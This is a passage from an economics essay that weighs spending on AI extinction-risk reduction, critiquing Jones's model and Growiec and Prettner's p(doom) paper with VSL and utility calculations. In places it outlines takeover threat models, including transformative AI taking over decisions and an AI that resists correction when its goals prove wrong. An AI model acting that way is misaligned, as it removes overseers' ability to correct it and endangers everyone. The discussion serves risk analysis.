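| $100 billion a year, Jones's figure in his slides | $1 trillion | 1 in 2,300 |
| 1% of GDP a year | $2.9 trillion | 1 in 800 |
| 15.8% of GDP a year | $46 trillion | 1 in 50 |

The last row is impossible at a risk of 1%, because the programme would have to remove twice as much risk as there is.

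To be worth its cost, spending 1% of GDP would have to remove an eighth of a 1% risk, a reduction of 1 in 800. That is demanding for a field with no agreed way to measure progress, although some researchers would call it modest. On Jones's assumptions, the same budget would reduce the risk by about 1 in 3,000, roughly a quarter of the required reduction.

Spending another $100 million a year is much easier to justify. If the risk is 1%, the money has to remove only one part in 23,000 of it to be worth the cost. A sceptic who thinks the extra spending has a 99% chance of achieving nothing should still support it if it would otherwise remove one part in 230 of the risk. Even if the total risk is only 1 in 2,000, removing a thousandth of it would be enough.

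These figures apply to each budget as a whole, which is a less strict test than whether its last dollar is worth spending. A $1 trillion programme could pass because its first $10 billion worked extremely well, while the other $990 billion achieved nothing. The case for a small budget therefore doesn't justify a large one, even when both appear to pass.

### What does more money buy?

There is much less evidence on the effect of safety spending than on the value of life. The evidence is better for asteroid defence. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path, and Chevalier estimates that the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024, so people can see roughly what the money achieved. She regards asteroid-deflection technology as both better and better defined than anything available for AI risk.

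Nobody can directly observe how much a research programme changes the chance of extinction from AI. Researchers can measure whether a new method makes a model behave better in tests, but they have to use judgement to estimate how that affects the chance of extinction.

Low current spending supports both optimists and sceptics. If hardly anyone has worked on a problem, good, cheap projects may still need funding, but donors may also have held back because they couldn't find such projects. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* raised the possibility that some projects might even do harm. If a programme had a three in four chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a one in four chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit would be half that of a programme certain to lower the risk by that amount, and at even odds it would be zero.

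Turning money into research also takes time, whereas Jones assumes that people can begin spending the full amount at once. If safety spending started at $100 million a year and doubled every year, it would take more than eleven years to reach 1% of GDP, which is longer than the time before the danger in his baseline. If companies already spend another $2 billion, it would still take seven years.

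Experienced researchers are a particular constraint because training them takes years. Suppose a doubled budget raised salaries by half and the number of researchers by a third. A funder who expected twice the work would get only a third more. The higher salaries wouldn't be lost to society the way wasted equipment is, since the researchers could spend the money, but they wouldn't lower the risk.

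Computing power may be just as scarce. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites a note by Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI, who report that computing power accounts for most of what AI companies spend. Safety researchers who need to run the largest models compete for chips with the people building the next ones. While the supply of chips is fixed, spending more on safety research partly means doing less of something else. That could help if it slowed AI development, but the cost would then include the delay to AI's benefits.

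The same issue arises with possible strategies that Jones lists in his August slides, such as slowing down to invest in safety research or concentrating on narrow AI, for example for medicine. The main cost of either would be the products and profits that people gave up, so the budget for safety research would be only part of the total.

### When competitors respond

Competition between developers can undo some of the benefit of safety spending. Jones described to Gilson a race in which each AI company can justify taking part on the grounds that it may be safer than the others. If a government paid for safety research without changing these incentives, companies might use the results to release more powerful systems sooner.

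Chevalier worries most that if the United States restricted AI development to reduce the risk, other countries might respond by taking more risk. She thinks this is most likely in countries where people would gain more from AI's immediate economic benefits.

How well the spending works depends on what it pays for. If the United States published a method for making AI systems safer, other countries could use it without paying. That would be unfair to American taxpayers, but it would make the spending more effective. If the United States held back its own companies instead, the risk might fall by less than expected or not at all.

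A programme with a good return can remain worthwhile even if rivals undo much of its reduction in risk. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate and the values in the running example, the benefit is 3.2 times the cost, so rivals would have to undo more than two-thirds of the reduction before the cost exceeded the benefit. At Jones's price, the programme is not worth its cost even if no rival responds.

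The answer also depends on how AI might kill people. Jones considers both a superintelligent system that people can't control and a person who uses AI to design a lethal virus that spreads for three weeks before anyone has symptoms. Safeguards on the leading models would do little to prevent the virus if another capable model had none, a situation Jones compares to giving eight billion people access to the nuclear button. But vaccines, protective equipment and early detection would help against an engineered virus whichever model someone used to design it. Most of the money in Shulman and Thornley's programme goes to defences of this kind, so its cost may be a reasonable guide to the cost of reducing that part of the risk from AI. It is a much weaker guide to the cost of controlling a superintelligent system.

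## What do growth and future generations add?

The calculations so far assume that people who survive the danger will live much as people do today, and count only living Americans. If AI goes well, survivors could be far richer and live much longer, and many people could be born who would otherwise never exist. Jones calls his $10 million value of life conservative because it leaves out any benefits from AI. How much those benefits add depends on which ones we count.

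### Richer survivors

Suppose consumption starts growing now, the danger comes in year ten, and the person in the running example doesn't discount the future. Without growth, the 30 years after the danger are worth 30 × 4.5 = 135 years of current consumption. If consumption grows at a rate g, it is e^(gt) times today's level after t years. Flow utility in that year is 4.5 + gt with logarithmic utility and 5.5 − e^(−gt) at θ = 2. Adding it up from year 10 to year 40 gives the value of the remaining years:

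| Growth | Value at θ = 1 | Increase | Value at θ = 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | – | 135 | – |
| 2% a year | 150 | 11% | 147 | 9% |
| 10% a year | 210 | 56% | 162 | 20% |
| Unlimited consumption | no limit | no limit | 165 | 22% |

With 10% growth, this person would consume about $152,000 in year ten and $3 million in year 40. At θ = 2, this growth makes the remaining years only a fifth more valuable, because flow utility is already 4.5 and can never rise above the intercept of 5.5. Jones illustrates this in his August 2025 slides by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. If the growth begins only after the danger has passed, the increases are smaller, at 33% for θ = 1 and 15% for θ = 2.

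With the units corrected, the first dollar of safety spending in Jones's baseline returns 42 cents. At θ = 2, unlimited wealth for the survivors would raise the return to only 52 cents, so no amount of growth could make the spending worthwhile. With logarithmic utility, 10% growth raises the return to 66 cents, and the first dollar would break even only if consumption grew by about 25% a year for 40 years.

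### Counting growth twice

Even these increases may be too large. A worker who turns down a dangerous job is protecting the future they expect to have, including any pay rises. If the workers in wage studies expected their consumption to grow by 2% a year, their VSL of $10 million already includes that growth, so adding it would count it twice.

To avoid this, we can choose the intercept so that 40 years of life with 2% growth are worth the 180 years of consumption that the VSL implies. At θ = 2, this lowers today's flow utility from 4.5 to about 4.2. The 30 years after the danger are then worth 137 years of current consumption with 2% growth and 152 with 10% growth, so faster growth from AI raises their value by 11%. With logarithmic utility, the values are 138 and 198, an increase of about 43%.

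Using a future VSL can also overstate the effect of growth. Agencies raise their VSLs as incomes rise, so a death in year ten could be valued at the VSL of year ten. At θ = 2 and 10% growth, a year of life would then be worth about $2.1 million, more than eight times today's $250,000. But the person's wellbeing in that year would be only 14% higher than it is now. The rest of the increase arises because an extra dollar would matter much less to someone so rich. A dollar in year ten would add about as much wellbeing as 14 cents today, which amounts to discounting future money at 20% a year, while the highest rate Shulman and Thornley use is 7%.

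### Paying now or paying later

For the same reason, people who expect to be richer lose more wellbeing by paying now than by paying later. In the example with 10% growth, a dollar paid today reduces wellbeing about 7.4 times as much as a dollar paid in year ten. Growth therefore makes survival more valuable but also gives people a reason to delay paying for it.

Suppose the person gives up the same share of consumption each year for ten years to remove a 1% risk. At θ = 2, without discounting, they would give up at most 11.9% if consumption never grew, 13.5% if it grew by 10% a year only after the danger had passed, and 20.3% if it grew by 10% a year from now on. Most of the increase from 11.9% to 20.3% therefore comes from the person getting richer during the decade, rather than from the better life afterwards.

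In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply this idea to whole societies. Because richer societies will sacrifice more for safety, the risk of catastrophe could first rise with technology and then fall as people spend more to reduce the risk. Faster growth in every sector could then lower the total risk by shortening the dangerous period. They make exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where faster growth directly adds to the risk.

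The second exception matters for AI because the same technology that is expected to make people rich might also kill them. If the danger comes before most of the growth, people will have to pay for safety out of incomes close to today's.

### Longer lives

AI could also help people live longer, for instance by curing cancer and heart disease. The ceiling on utility doesn't limit the value of extra years, because each one adds a full year's wellbeing. In the running example at θ = 2, unlimited consumption for all 30 remaining years is worth no more than living another 6.7 years at today's standard of living. Ten extra years would raise the value of the life ahead by a third, and 30 would double it.

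Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares these benefits by asking how large a risk of extinction society should accept in return for them. Society can adopt an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, but there is a one-off chance that it kills everyone immediately. He assumes that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, that people live for 100 years on average, and that society discounts the future at 1% a year before allowing for mortality. In some cases AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The largest acceptable risks are:

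| Curvature | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The value of faster growth depends heavily on curvature, which economists disagree about. The acceptable risk for growth alone falls from 35% to 1.9% as curvature rises from about 1 to 3. When longer lives are included, the acceptable risk never falls below a quarter. Solving the same model at θ = 2 with half the death rate but ordinary 2% growth still gives an acceptable risk of about 26%, so almost all of the 29% comes from living longer.

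Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Escaping cancer and escaping an AI catastrophe both give a person more years of life, so people can compare the two without asking how much they enjoy extra consumption.

Doubling life expectancy is a very optimistic assumption, though, and the extra years mostly come at the end of life, when discounting reduces their value most. Ten more years add 33% to the value of remaining life without discounting, but 27% at a 1% discount rate, 18% at 3% and 7% at 7%. The extra years would also be worth less if people spent them in poor health.

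Once the units in Jones's baseline are corrected, even long lives and great wealth together barely justify the first dollar of safety spending, unless the risk is higher or safety is cheaper than the baseline assumes. If AI doubled the 30 remaining years of life, that dollar would return 85 cents, ignoring any further discounting of the extra years. If survivors also had unlimited consumption, it would return $1.03 at θ = 2.

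### The same benefits are a reason to build AI

Jones's work on safety spending takes the development of AI as given, so AI's benefits can only increase the amount worth spending. If safety measures slow AI down, however, the benefits lost through the delay count against those measures.

Suppose AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. Delaying it by a year then exposes each person to an extra 0.5% chance of dying. A selfish person would accept the delay only if it lowered the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point, which is all of the risk that spending can remove in Jones's baseline. In reality the threshold would be lower, because most of the people who died during the delay would be old and lose fewer years of life. Half a point is also a small reduction for someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 10%.

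Bostrom (2026) makes a broader argument of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because everyone now alive will eventually die without better medicine.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he reaches 65. The surgery comparison helps in deciding whether to build superintelligence at all, but it is less helpful in deciding how quickly, because a patient who can safely wait a year for a much better surgeon should usually wait.

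An Effective Altruism Forum post that summarises and extends Jones's model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, estimates the effect of a six-month pause. In this version, AI raises growth to 30% a year, and the pause lowers the yearly risk of extinction from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause does more harm than good, losing around 0.4% of the value of the future. It helps only if curvature is fairly low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk, but the gain can then reach 3.27%. The post also finds that people should accept less risk from AI if the economy would keep growing without it, since they would give up less by rejecting AI.

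These results concern measures that delay AI. Research that makes AI safer without slowing its development doesn't have this drawback, and neither do vaccines against engineered viruses.

### One more generation

Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. Jones includes them by adding their wellbeing to the value of survivors' remaining lives. In his example, he counts one future generation, the same size as the present population. He values each future life at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40 and has roughly half their life left. He regards this as cautious because future people could be richer and live longer than people today.

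Counting this one generation raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP a year. In the simulations, the average share rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the proportion of draws in which people should spend nothing falls from 33.1% to 15%.

Jones writes that adding the future generation is equivalent to tripling the value of life, since one plus two is three. But solving his equation with a tripled value gives only 27.4%. To get 29.5%, we have to reduce the value of present lives from 180 to 135 years of consumption to allow for the ten-year wait, while leaving future lives at 2 × 180 = 360. The total is then 495, or about 3.7 times 135. This is sensible because people who haven't been born yet don't use up any of their lives during the wait.

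Counting future people affects the result even more once the units are corrected. Including one future generation raises the return on the baseline's first dollar from 42 cents to $1.55, and raises optimal spending from zero to about 4.9% of GDP a year. (If we also allow for the difference between GDP and consumption, the return is about $1.02, which barely covers the cost.) Adding one generation therefore strengthens the case for spending by more than either of the benefits to survivors does.

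There is no obvious reason to stop at one generation. If we give the same value to every future life, however distant, the corrected baseline gives:

| Future generations counted | Optimal share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000,000 | 97% |

In the last row, people would have to live on about $1,500 a year for a decade. At θ = 2, each of those years would be much worse than being dead. In return, spending 97% instead of 49% would lower the risk of extinction by less than 0.02 percentage points.

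### Do future lives outweigh everything else?

Longtermists, who are especially concerned with the long-term future, often argue that lost future lives outweigh everything else in any calculation about extinction. Humanity could survive for a very long time, so an enormous number of people might one day live. If their lives would probably be good, and if it is better for more good lives to exist, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction could be worth more than almost anything else money can buy.

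Many people reject the last premise because they think that killing someone is a terrible harm but that nobody is harmed if a person never comes into existence. On that view, we need not spend any of today's budget to bring about the million generations in the table. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) instead grant that future people matter equally, but use standard population models to dispute that reducing extinction risk should therefore be the top priority.

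Shulman and Thornley object to using the longtermist argument to guide democratic governments because it would justify extreme burdens on people alive today. A government that followed it might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky research, or build underground colonies whose residents were permanently cut off from everyone else and trained to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Voters would reject such a government, so Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument can't set policy in a democracy.

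This objection concerns what governments can and should impose on their citizens. It doesn't show that future lives have little value, and a longtermist could accept it while still giving their own money to reduce the risk.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments don't need the longtermist argument, because the interests of present people already justify most of the useful spending. They expect the best projects to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and further projects to achieve much less, partly because safety measures overlap. In their example, an engineered virus has a 10% chance of spreading to more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would lower the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but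 adding the second after the first would lower it by only another 0.25.

At the prices Shulman and Thornley assume, present lives alone are enough to justify spending on safety. At Jones's higher price and a 1% risk, a government that counted only living Americans would spend nothing, while one that counted 100 future generations would remove nearly all of the risk that money can remove. Whether to count future people therefore matters most when safety is expensive.

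Shulman and Thornley suggest a middle course between ignoring future people and letting them outweigh everyone else, which is to count whatever present people would willingly pay on their behalf. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on things that mainly help future generations, such as refuges where a few survivors could preserve civilisation. There is some precedent for counting moral commitments, since the US Department of Justice has considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

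Economists sometimes leave altruism out when they value safety, because people who care about others' safety also care about what those others pay for it. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't have to pay for refuges built today, so there is no matching cost to include.

Public concern for the future may also depend on how much people have thought about it. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. The figure was 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. These answers show that opinions can change, but don't measure how much anyone would pay.

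Giving more weight to the future can also strengthen the case for building AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones lowers the discount rate and recalculates the acceptable extinction risk in return for unlimited consumption. At θ = 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because lower mortality benefits every later generation and leads to a larger population. The 91% depends on a discount rate that leaves the future with AI almost undiscounted. In a simpler case, where the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live, a society that adds up everyone's wellbeing without discounting should accept a risk of up to 50%.

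### Whose lives, and whose VSL?

Most of the people extinction would kill live outside the United States, and preventing it for Americans protects them too. Shulman and Thornley point out that the Biden administration counted the harm American carbon emissions do to people in other countries, so a government could do the same for catastrophic risk.

How much this adds depends on the value given to a foreign life. Suppose that the other 7.7 billion people have as many years left as the person in the running example but consume a fifth as much. If the VSL rises in proportion to consumption, theirs is $2 million. Cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points is then worth about $12.8 trillion to the whole world, compared with $2.3 trillion to Americans alone. If everyone has the American VSL of $10 million, the same cut is worth about $55 trillion to the world.

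On Jones's assumptions about the first dollar, such a cut would cost $8.3 trillion. Each dollar would then return $1.54 with the lower foreign VSL and about $6.60 with the American one, up from 28 cents. If Americans paid the full cost, they would need to value a foreign life at only about a ninth of their own to break even.

These returns depend on reading the "one full year's GDP" in Jones's measure of effectiveness as American GDP. If he means world GDP, which is roughly $100 trillion, the same cut in risk costs more than three times as much, and the return falls to about 45 cents with the lower foreign VSL and $1.90 with the American one.

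The right VSL depends partly on who pays. If each country pays its share, it makes sense for each to use its own citizens' VSL. A government that taxed people with a VSL of $2 million as if it were $10 million would make them spend more on safety than they want, leaving them less for food, housing and medicine.

If Americans pay for everyone, the lower VSL is harder to defend. With logarithmic utility, a dollar matters five times as much to someone in a poorer country who consumes a fifth as much as an American. If that person would pay $100 for a safer year and the American would pay $500, both would make the same sacrifice, and in that sense they value their lives equally. Their VSLs differ only because one of them has less money.

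People in poorer countries might still want a different balance between safety and growth. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones says that an extra thousand dollars is worth more to someone who is poor, so poorer countries could be more willing to accept the risks of AI if it greatly raised their living standards. People in these countries could benefit from a safety programme that rich countries paid for, but they might reasonably object if it also delayed their growth.

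## How much does the answer depend on the value set on being alive?

The running example uses a VSL of $10 million, but $5 million or $15 million would also fit the evidence. The choice determines the intercept ū in flow utility, because v = ū − 1 when θ = 2 and consumption is at today's level. Spread over 40 years, VSLs of $5 million, $10 million and $15 million give a v of 2.25, 4.5 and 6.75, so ū is 3.25, 5.5 and 7.75 respectively.

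Consumption per person also affects v but is much less uncertain. It was $55,917 in 2023 and $58,499 in 2024, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Per Capita Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2025). Using the 2024 figure would lower v only from 4.5 to 4.3.

### Small risks and certain death

Suppose again that a risk of death is immediate and a person can pay for its removal with a fixed share of consumption for life. At θ = 2, the most they would pay is:

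| VSL | v | ū | To remove a 1% risk | To remove a 10% risk | To remove certain death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 2.25 | 3.25 | 2.2% | 18% | 69% |
| $10 million | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.3% | 31% | 82% |
| $15 million | 6.75 | 7.75 | 6.3% | 40% | 87% |

Tripling the VSL nearly triples the payment for removing a 1% risk, but raises the payment for avoiding certain death by only a quarter. For small risks, the payment is close to the linear figure, which is proportional to the VSL. A person facing certain death would already give up most of their income, so they have little left to pay if they value life more highly.

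The same is true if people pay only in the ten years before the danger. In the running example, they would pay at most 5.8% of consumption a year to remove a 1% risk if the VSL is $5 million, 10.9% if it is $10 million and 15.5% if it is $15 million. The answer therefore rises almost in proportion to the VSL when the risk is 1%, but depends on it much less when the risk is very high.

### When is life no better than death?

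The $10,200 a year that the person in the running example would keep when facing certain death is the level of consumption at which flow utility is zero. Choosing an intercept is the same as choosing this break-even level, which is easier to judge:

| Curvature | VSL of $5 million | VSL of $10 million | VSL of $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | $5,900 | $620 | $66 |
| θ = 1.5 | $12,400 | $5,300 | $2,900 |
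| θ = 2 | $17,200 | $10,200 | $7,200 |

Some of these amounts are hard to believe. The previous section assumed that people outside the United States consume a fifth as much as Americans, or about $11,200 a year. At θ = 2 and a VSL of $5 million, the formula implies that such a person would be better off dead. With logarithmic utility and a VSL of $15 million, it implies that life on $66 a year is just worth living, though nobody could survive on that.

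Wage studies can't determine the break-even level, because they measure small changes in risk and pay among people with ordinary incomes in fairly rich countries. The utility function extends their results to incomes that hardly any of those workers had. The break-even level matters little for a payment of 4% of consumption, which leaves people far above any of the levels in the table, but it largely determines the answer for a payment of 80%.

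### Jones's high and low values

Jones tries VSLs of $5 million and $15 million in his model of optimal spending. He chose the lower figure for readers who think that existing estimates are too high, and the higher one to allow for some of AI's benefits, such as longer lives. In his units, the results are:

| VSL | Optimal share of GDP | Mitigable risk removed | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
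| $5 million | 8.3% | 44% | 0.78% |
| $10 million | 15.8% | 67% | 0.67% |
| $15 million | 20.2% | 75% | 0.62% |

Halving the VSL has the same effect on spending as halving the risk, because his equation multiplies the two. Raising the VSL by $5 million adds less to spending than lowering it by $5 million takes away.

Solving his equation for other values gives an optimal share of 0.6% of GDP at a VSL of $2.5 million, 8.3% at $5 million, 15.8% at $10 million and 23.2% at $20 million, so each doubling of the VSL adds about 7.5 percentage points. In his baseline, spending a further tenth of GDP every year for ten years halves the risk that the next dollar removes. If people value their lives twice as highly, that smaller reduction is worth as much to them as the larger one was before. That alone would lead them to spend another tenth of GDP, but they stop somewhat earlier because each further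 cut in consumption hurts more.

The pattern doesn't hold at low VSLs. The first dollar of safety spending returns $4.23 at a VSL of $10 million, and its return is proportional to the VSL, so it falls to $1 at a VSL of about $2.4 million. People should spend nothing below that threshold, but they should spend 1% of GDP once the VSL reaches about $2.6 million. The lowest estimate behind EPA's central value is $1.34 million, which would justify no spending, but every value that US agencies recommend is well above the threshold.

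That margin depends on Jones's units. Counting all ten years of payments raises the threshold at a 1% risk to about $24 million, which is above even the health department's high value of $21.5 million. At a 10% risk, the corrected threshold is $2.4 million. A VSL of either $7 million or $14 million is therefore too low to justify any spending at a 1% risk and high enough to justify some at 10%. The choice between them could change the answer at a risk of about 2% or 3%, where the threshold is around $8 million to $12 million.

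### What else moves when curvature changes?

Jones includes ū in his utility function but gives no number for it, and instead sets the value of remaining life directly at 180 years of consumption. This makes the model easier to solve, but ū then has to change whenever θ does. To keep v at 4.5, ū must equal 4.5 + 1/(θ − 1), so it is 6.5 at θ = 1.5 and 5.0 at θ = 3.

We could instead hold ū at 5.5, its value in the running example, and let the value of life change with θ. The optimal shares below are again in Jones's units:

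| Curvature | ū needed to keep the VSL at $10 million | Optimal share with that VSL | VSL if ū stays at 5.5 | Optimal share with that ū |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 19% | $16.7 million | 26% |
| 1.2 | 9.5 | 17% | $1.1 million | 0 |
| 1.5 | 6.5 | 17% | $7.8 million | 14% |
| 2 | 5.5 | 16% | $10 million | 16% |
| 3 | 5.0 | 14% | $11.1 million | 15% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 12% | $11.7 million | 13% |

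As the curvature θ rises, spending declines slowly and steadily if the value of a statistical life (VSL) is held fixed. If the intercept ū is held fixed instead, spending falls from 26% to zero and then rises to 16%. When θ is between 1 and about 1.18, fixing ū at 5.5 implies that an American with an average income today would be better off dead.

The odd results in the last column come from how the function is written. At today's consumption, the consumption term equals 1/(1 − θ), which is 2 at θ = 0.5, −5 at θ = 1.2 and −1 at θ = 2. The same intercept of 5.5 therefore implies a quite different value of being alive at each θ.

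Jones is right to hold the VSL fixed, because economists can estimate it from behaviour and nobody can observe ū. But this choice is also why his answer seems so insensitive to θ, the curvature of utility. Curvature could affect spending by changing how much utility people lose when they give up consumption, or by changing how good it is to be alive. Fixing the VSL allows only the first effect. A model that instead sets utility to zero at a chosen level of consumption allows both.

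### A planner who starts from subsistence

Growiec and Prettner take that approach in the April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*. They focus mainly on transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people. They divide the risk into four steps. Such AI must first arrive and then take over the important decisions. Extinction or permanent disempowerment follows if its goals conflict with human flourishing, or if its goals start out well but it resists correction when they later prove wrong. If each step has a probability of one half, the total risk is about 19%.

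They ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner acting on humanity's behalf would accept in return for faster growth, and how much consumption the planner would give up to eliminate the risk. They don't try to forecast the probabilities. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With one, it grows by 5% to 40% a year for as long as people survive. The planner adds up utility over the whole future, discounting it at 0.2% to 5% a year.

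Their flow utility is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where C is consumption divided by the amount a person needs to survive. At subsistence C is 1 and utility is zero, the same as after death. The function has no separate intercept, so the subsistence level and θ together determine how much a year of life is worth.

Growiec and Prettner report payments only for the logarithmic case. Their planner would give up at least 69% of consumption every year, forever, to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction. At a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, the figure is 87.5%. They say that if θ is higher, the planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up almost all consumption to make it safe.

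They have reasons for setting flow utility to zero at subsistence. If it could be negative, the planner might count extinction as an improvement. Zero is also a natural value at subsistence because a person who consumes less than that dies. Dividing consumption by a subsistence level should also make the results independent of the unit of measurement, such as dollars or yen. Finally, their approach avoids the awkward implication of Jones's function that many poor people would be better off dead.

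### A dollar a year

The subsistence level they used can be worked out from their results. With logarithmic utility, flow utility today is ln C₀, where C₀ is today's consumption in subsistence units, and growth adds g to it each year. The discounted average over the whole future is ln C₀ + g/ρ, where ρ is the discount rate. The planner's payment for removing a one-off risk p is therefore

w = 1 − exp(−p(ln C₀ + g/ρ))

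At 5% growth and a 5% discount rate, the planner would keep 30.86% of consumption to remove a 10% risk. That requires a C₀ of about 47,000 (ln C₀ ≈ 10.76). The largest risks the planner would accept imply the same C₀.

American consumption per person in early 2024 was $46,576 in 2017 prices, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real personal consumption expenditures per capita* (2024). Growiec and Prettner most likely used American consumption in dollars and in effect set subsistence at $1 a year, which gives a v of 10.8 with logarithmic utility. If they had measured consumption in cents and again set subsistence at one unit, v would have been about 15.4. Dividing by subsistence makes the unit irrelevant only if subsistence is a real amount that someone could live on.

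Such a low subsistence level makes life extremely valuable when θ is above 1. The table compares their calibration with one where subsistence is $1,000 a year. The conversion from v to a VSL uses 40 remaining years of life and consumption of $56,000.

| Curvature | v in their calibration | Implied VSL | v if subsistence is $1,000 | Implied VSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.2 | $7.2 million | 2.3 | $5.2 million |
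| 1 | 10.8 | $24 million | 4.0 | $9 million |
| 1.5 | 430 | almost $1 billion | 13 | $29 million |
| 2 | 47,000 | $105 billion | 55 | $123 million |

With logarithmic utility and a subsistence level of $1,000, their approach gives almost the same VSL as wage studies, without relying on those studies. With a subsistence level of $1, logarithmic utility gives a VSL of $24 million, which is high but within the range of estimates that the EPA uses. The VSLs at θ = 1.5 and θ = 2 are far outside that range.

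People's ordinary choices show that those values don't describe how they feel about their own lives. Workers accept extra risks of death of about 1 in 10,000 for modest extra pay, but at θ = 2, a person with these preferences wouldn't accept an immediate risk above 1 in 47,000 in return for unlimited wealth for life. That person would also give up nearly a third of their consumption for life, about $18,000 a year, to remove a single 1-in-100,000 risk, while someone with a VSL of $10 million would pay about $2.50 a year to remove the same risk.

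### Can extinction justify a higher value?

Growiec and Prettner could reply that a planner deciding about extinction shouldn't use a value of a statistical life (VSL) estimated from workers' job choices. Births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction, so that VSL may be too low for this purpose.

That is a good argument for counting future lives as well as present ones, but their planner already counts everyone who would live after the danger, because the sum of utility goes on forever. Neither that argument nor a subsistence level of a dollar a year is a reason to think that each year of life is worth thousands of times more than people's own choices imply.

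Another suggested way to allow for a special aversion to extinction is to raise the discount rate. This can work for a risk that continues year after year, because a constant chance of extinction reduces the weight of later years in the same way that discounting does. It doesn't work for a one-off risk. A planner with a greater aversion to extinction should pay more to remove the risk, but at 5% growth, raising the discount rate from 0.2% to 5% lowers the planner's payment for removing a 10% risk from 97% of consumption to 69%.

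### The same planner with an ordinary VSL

To see how much of their result comes from the zero point, we can replace ln C₀ with a v based on a VSL and leave everything else unchanged. With logarithmic utility, a 5% discount rate and a 10% immediate risk, the planner would pay these shares of consumption each year:

| AI growth | VSL of $5 million | VSL of $10 million | VSL of $15 million | Subsistence at $1 |
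|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 28% | 42% | 54% | 69% |
| 30% a year | 56% | 65% | 72% | 81% |

With a lower value of a statistical life (VSL), the payments fall substantially but remain large. They are less sensitive to the VSL when growth is fast, because more of the future's value then comes from growth. At 30% growth and a VSL of $10 million, growth adds 6 to an average flow utility of 10.5. The payments are also less sensitive when the planner is patient, because most of the utility then lies far in the future, when people would be very rich. At 5% growth and a 0.2% discount rate, the lower VSL reduces the payment only from 97% to 95%.

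The zero point matters even less if extinction is certain but a century away. At a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would pay 92% of consumption to prevent it, or 89% with a VSL of $10 million.

Using a normal VSL changes the answer much more when curvature is higher. At θ = 2 and a 5% discount rate, under their calibration the planner would pay so much to remove a 10% risk that people would start out with about $5 a year to live on if AI growth were 5%. With a VSL of $10 million, the planner would pay 50% of consumption at 5% growth and 79% at 30% growth.

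These payments aren't directly comparable to the share of GDP in Jones's model, where people spend money for ten years before the danger comes. Growiec and Prettner's planner pays forever, starting when AI takes over, so most of the money comes from the wealth that AI creates. At 30% growth, people who gave up 81% of their consumption would return to today's standard of living in less than six years. A government that wants safer AI before a takeover has to pay for it out of much lower incomes.

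### How much risk would the planner accept?

The zero point has its greatest effect on how much risk the planner would accept. Growiec and Prettner calculate the largest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth taking for AI growth, alongside a further 0.003% chance of extinction after 50 years. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the results are:

| Curvature | Subsistence at $1 | VSL of $10 million |
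|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 10% |

They prefer a θ above 1, citing empirical estimates, and treat 1.5 as realistic. They therefore conclude that a planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. With an ordinary VSL, the same planner would accept a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. This disturbing answer follows from their own assumptions about growth and discounting when a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption.

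Their other results at θ = 1.5 change just as much. They find that if AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, it would be worth building only if people survived for at least 196 years after the takeover. With a VSL of $10 million, 56 years would be enough. The planner would also accept at most a 1.2% chance that a well-behaved AI later turned out to be impossible to correct and killed everyone after 50 years. With a VSL of $10 million, the planner would accept an 84% chance, because at a 3% discount rate a year of life 50 years from now counts for less than a quarter as much as one today.

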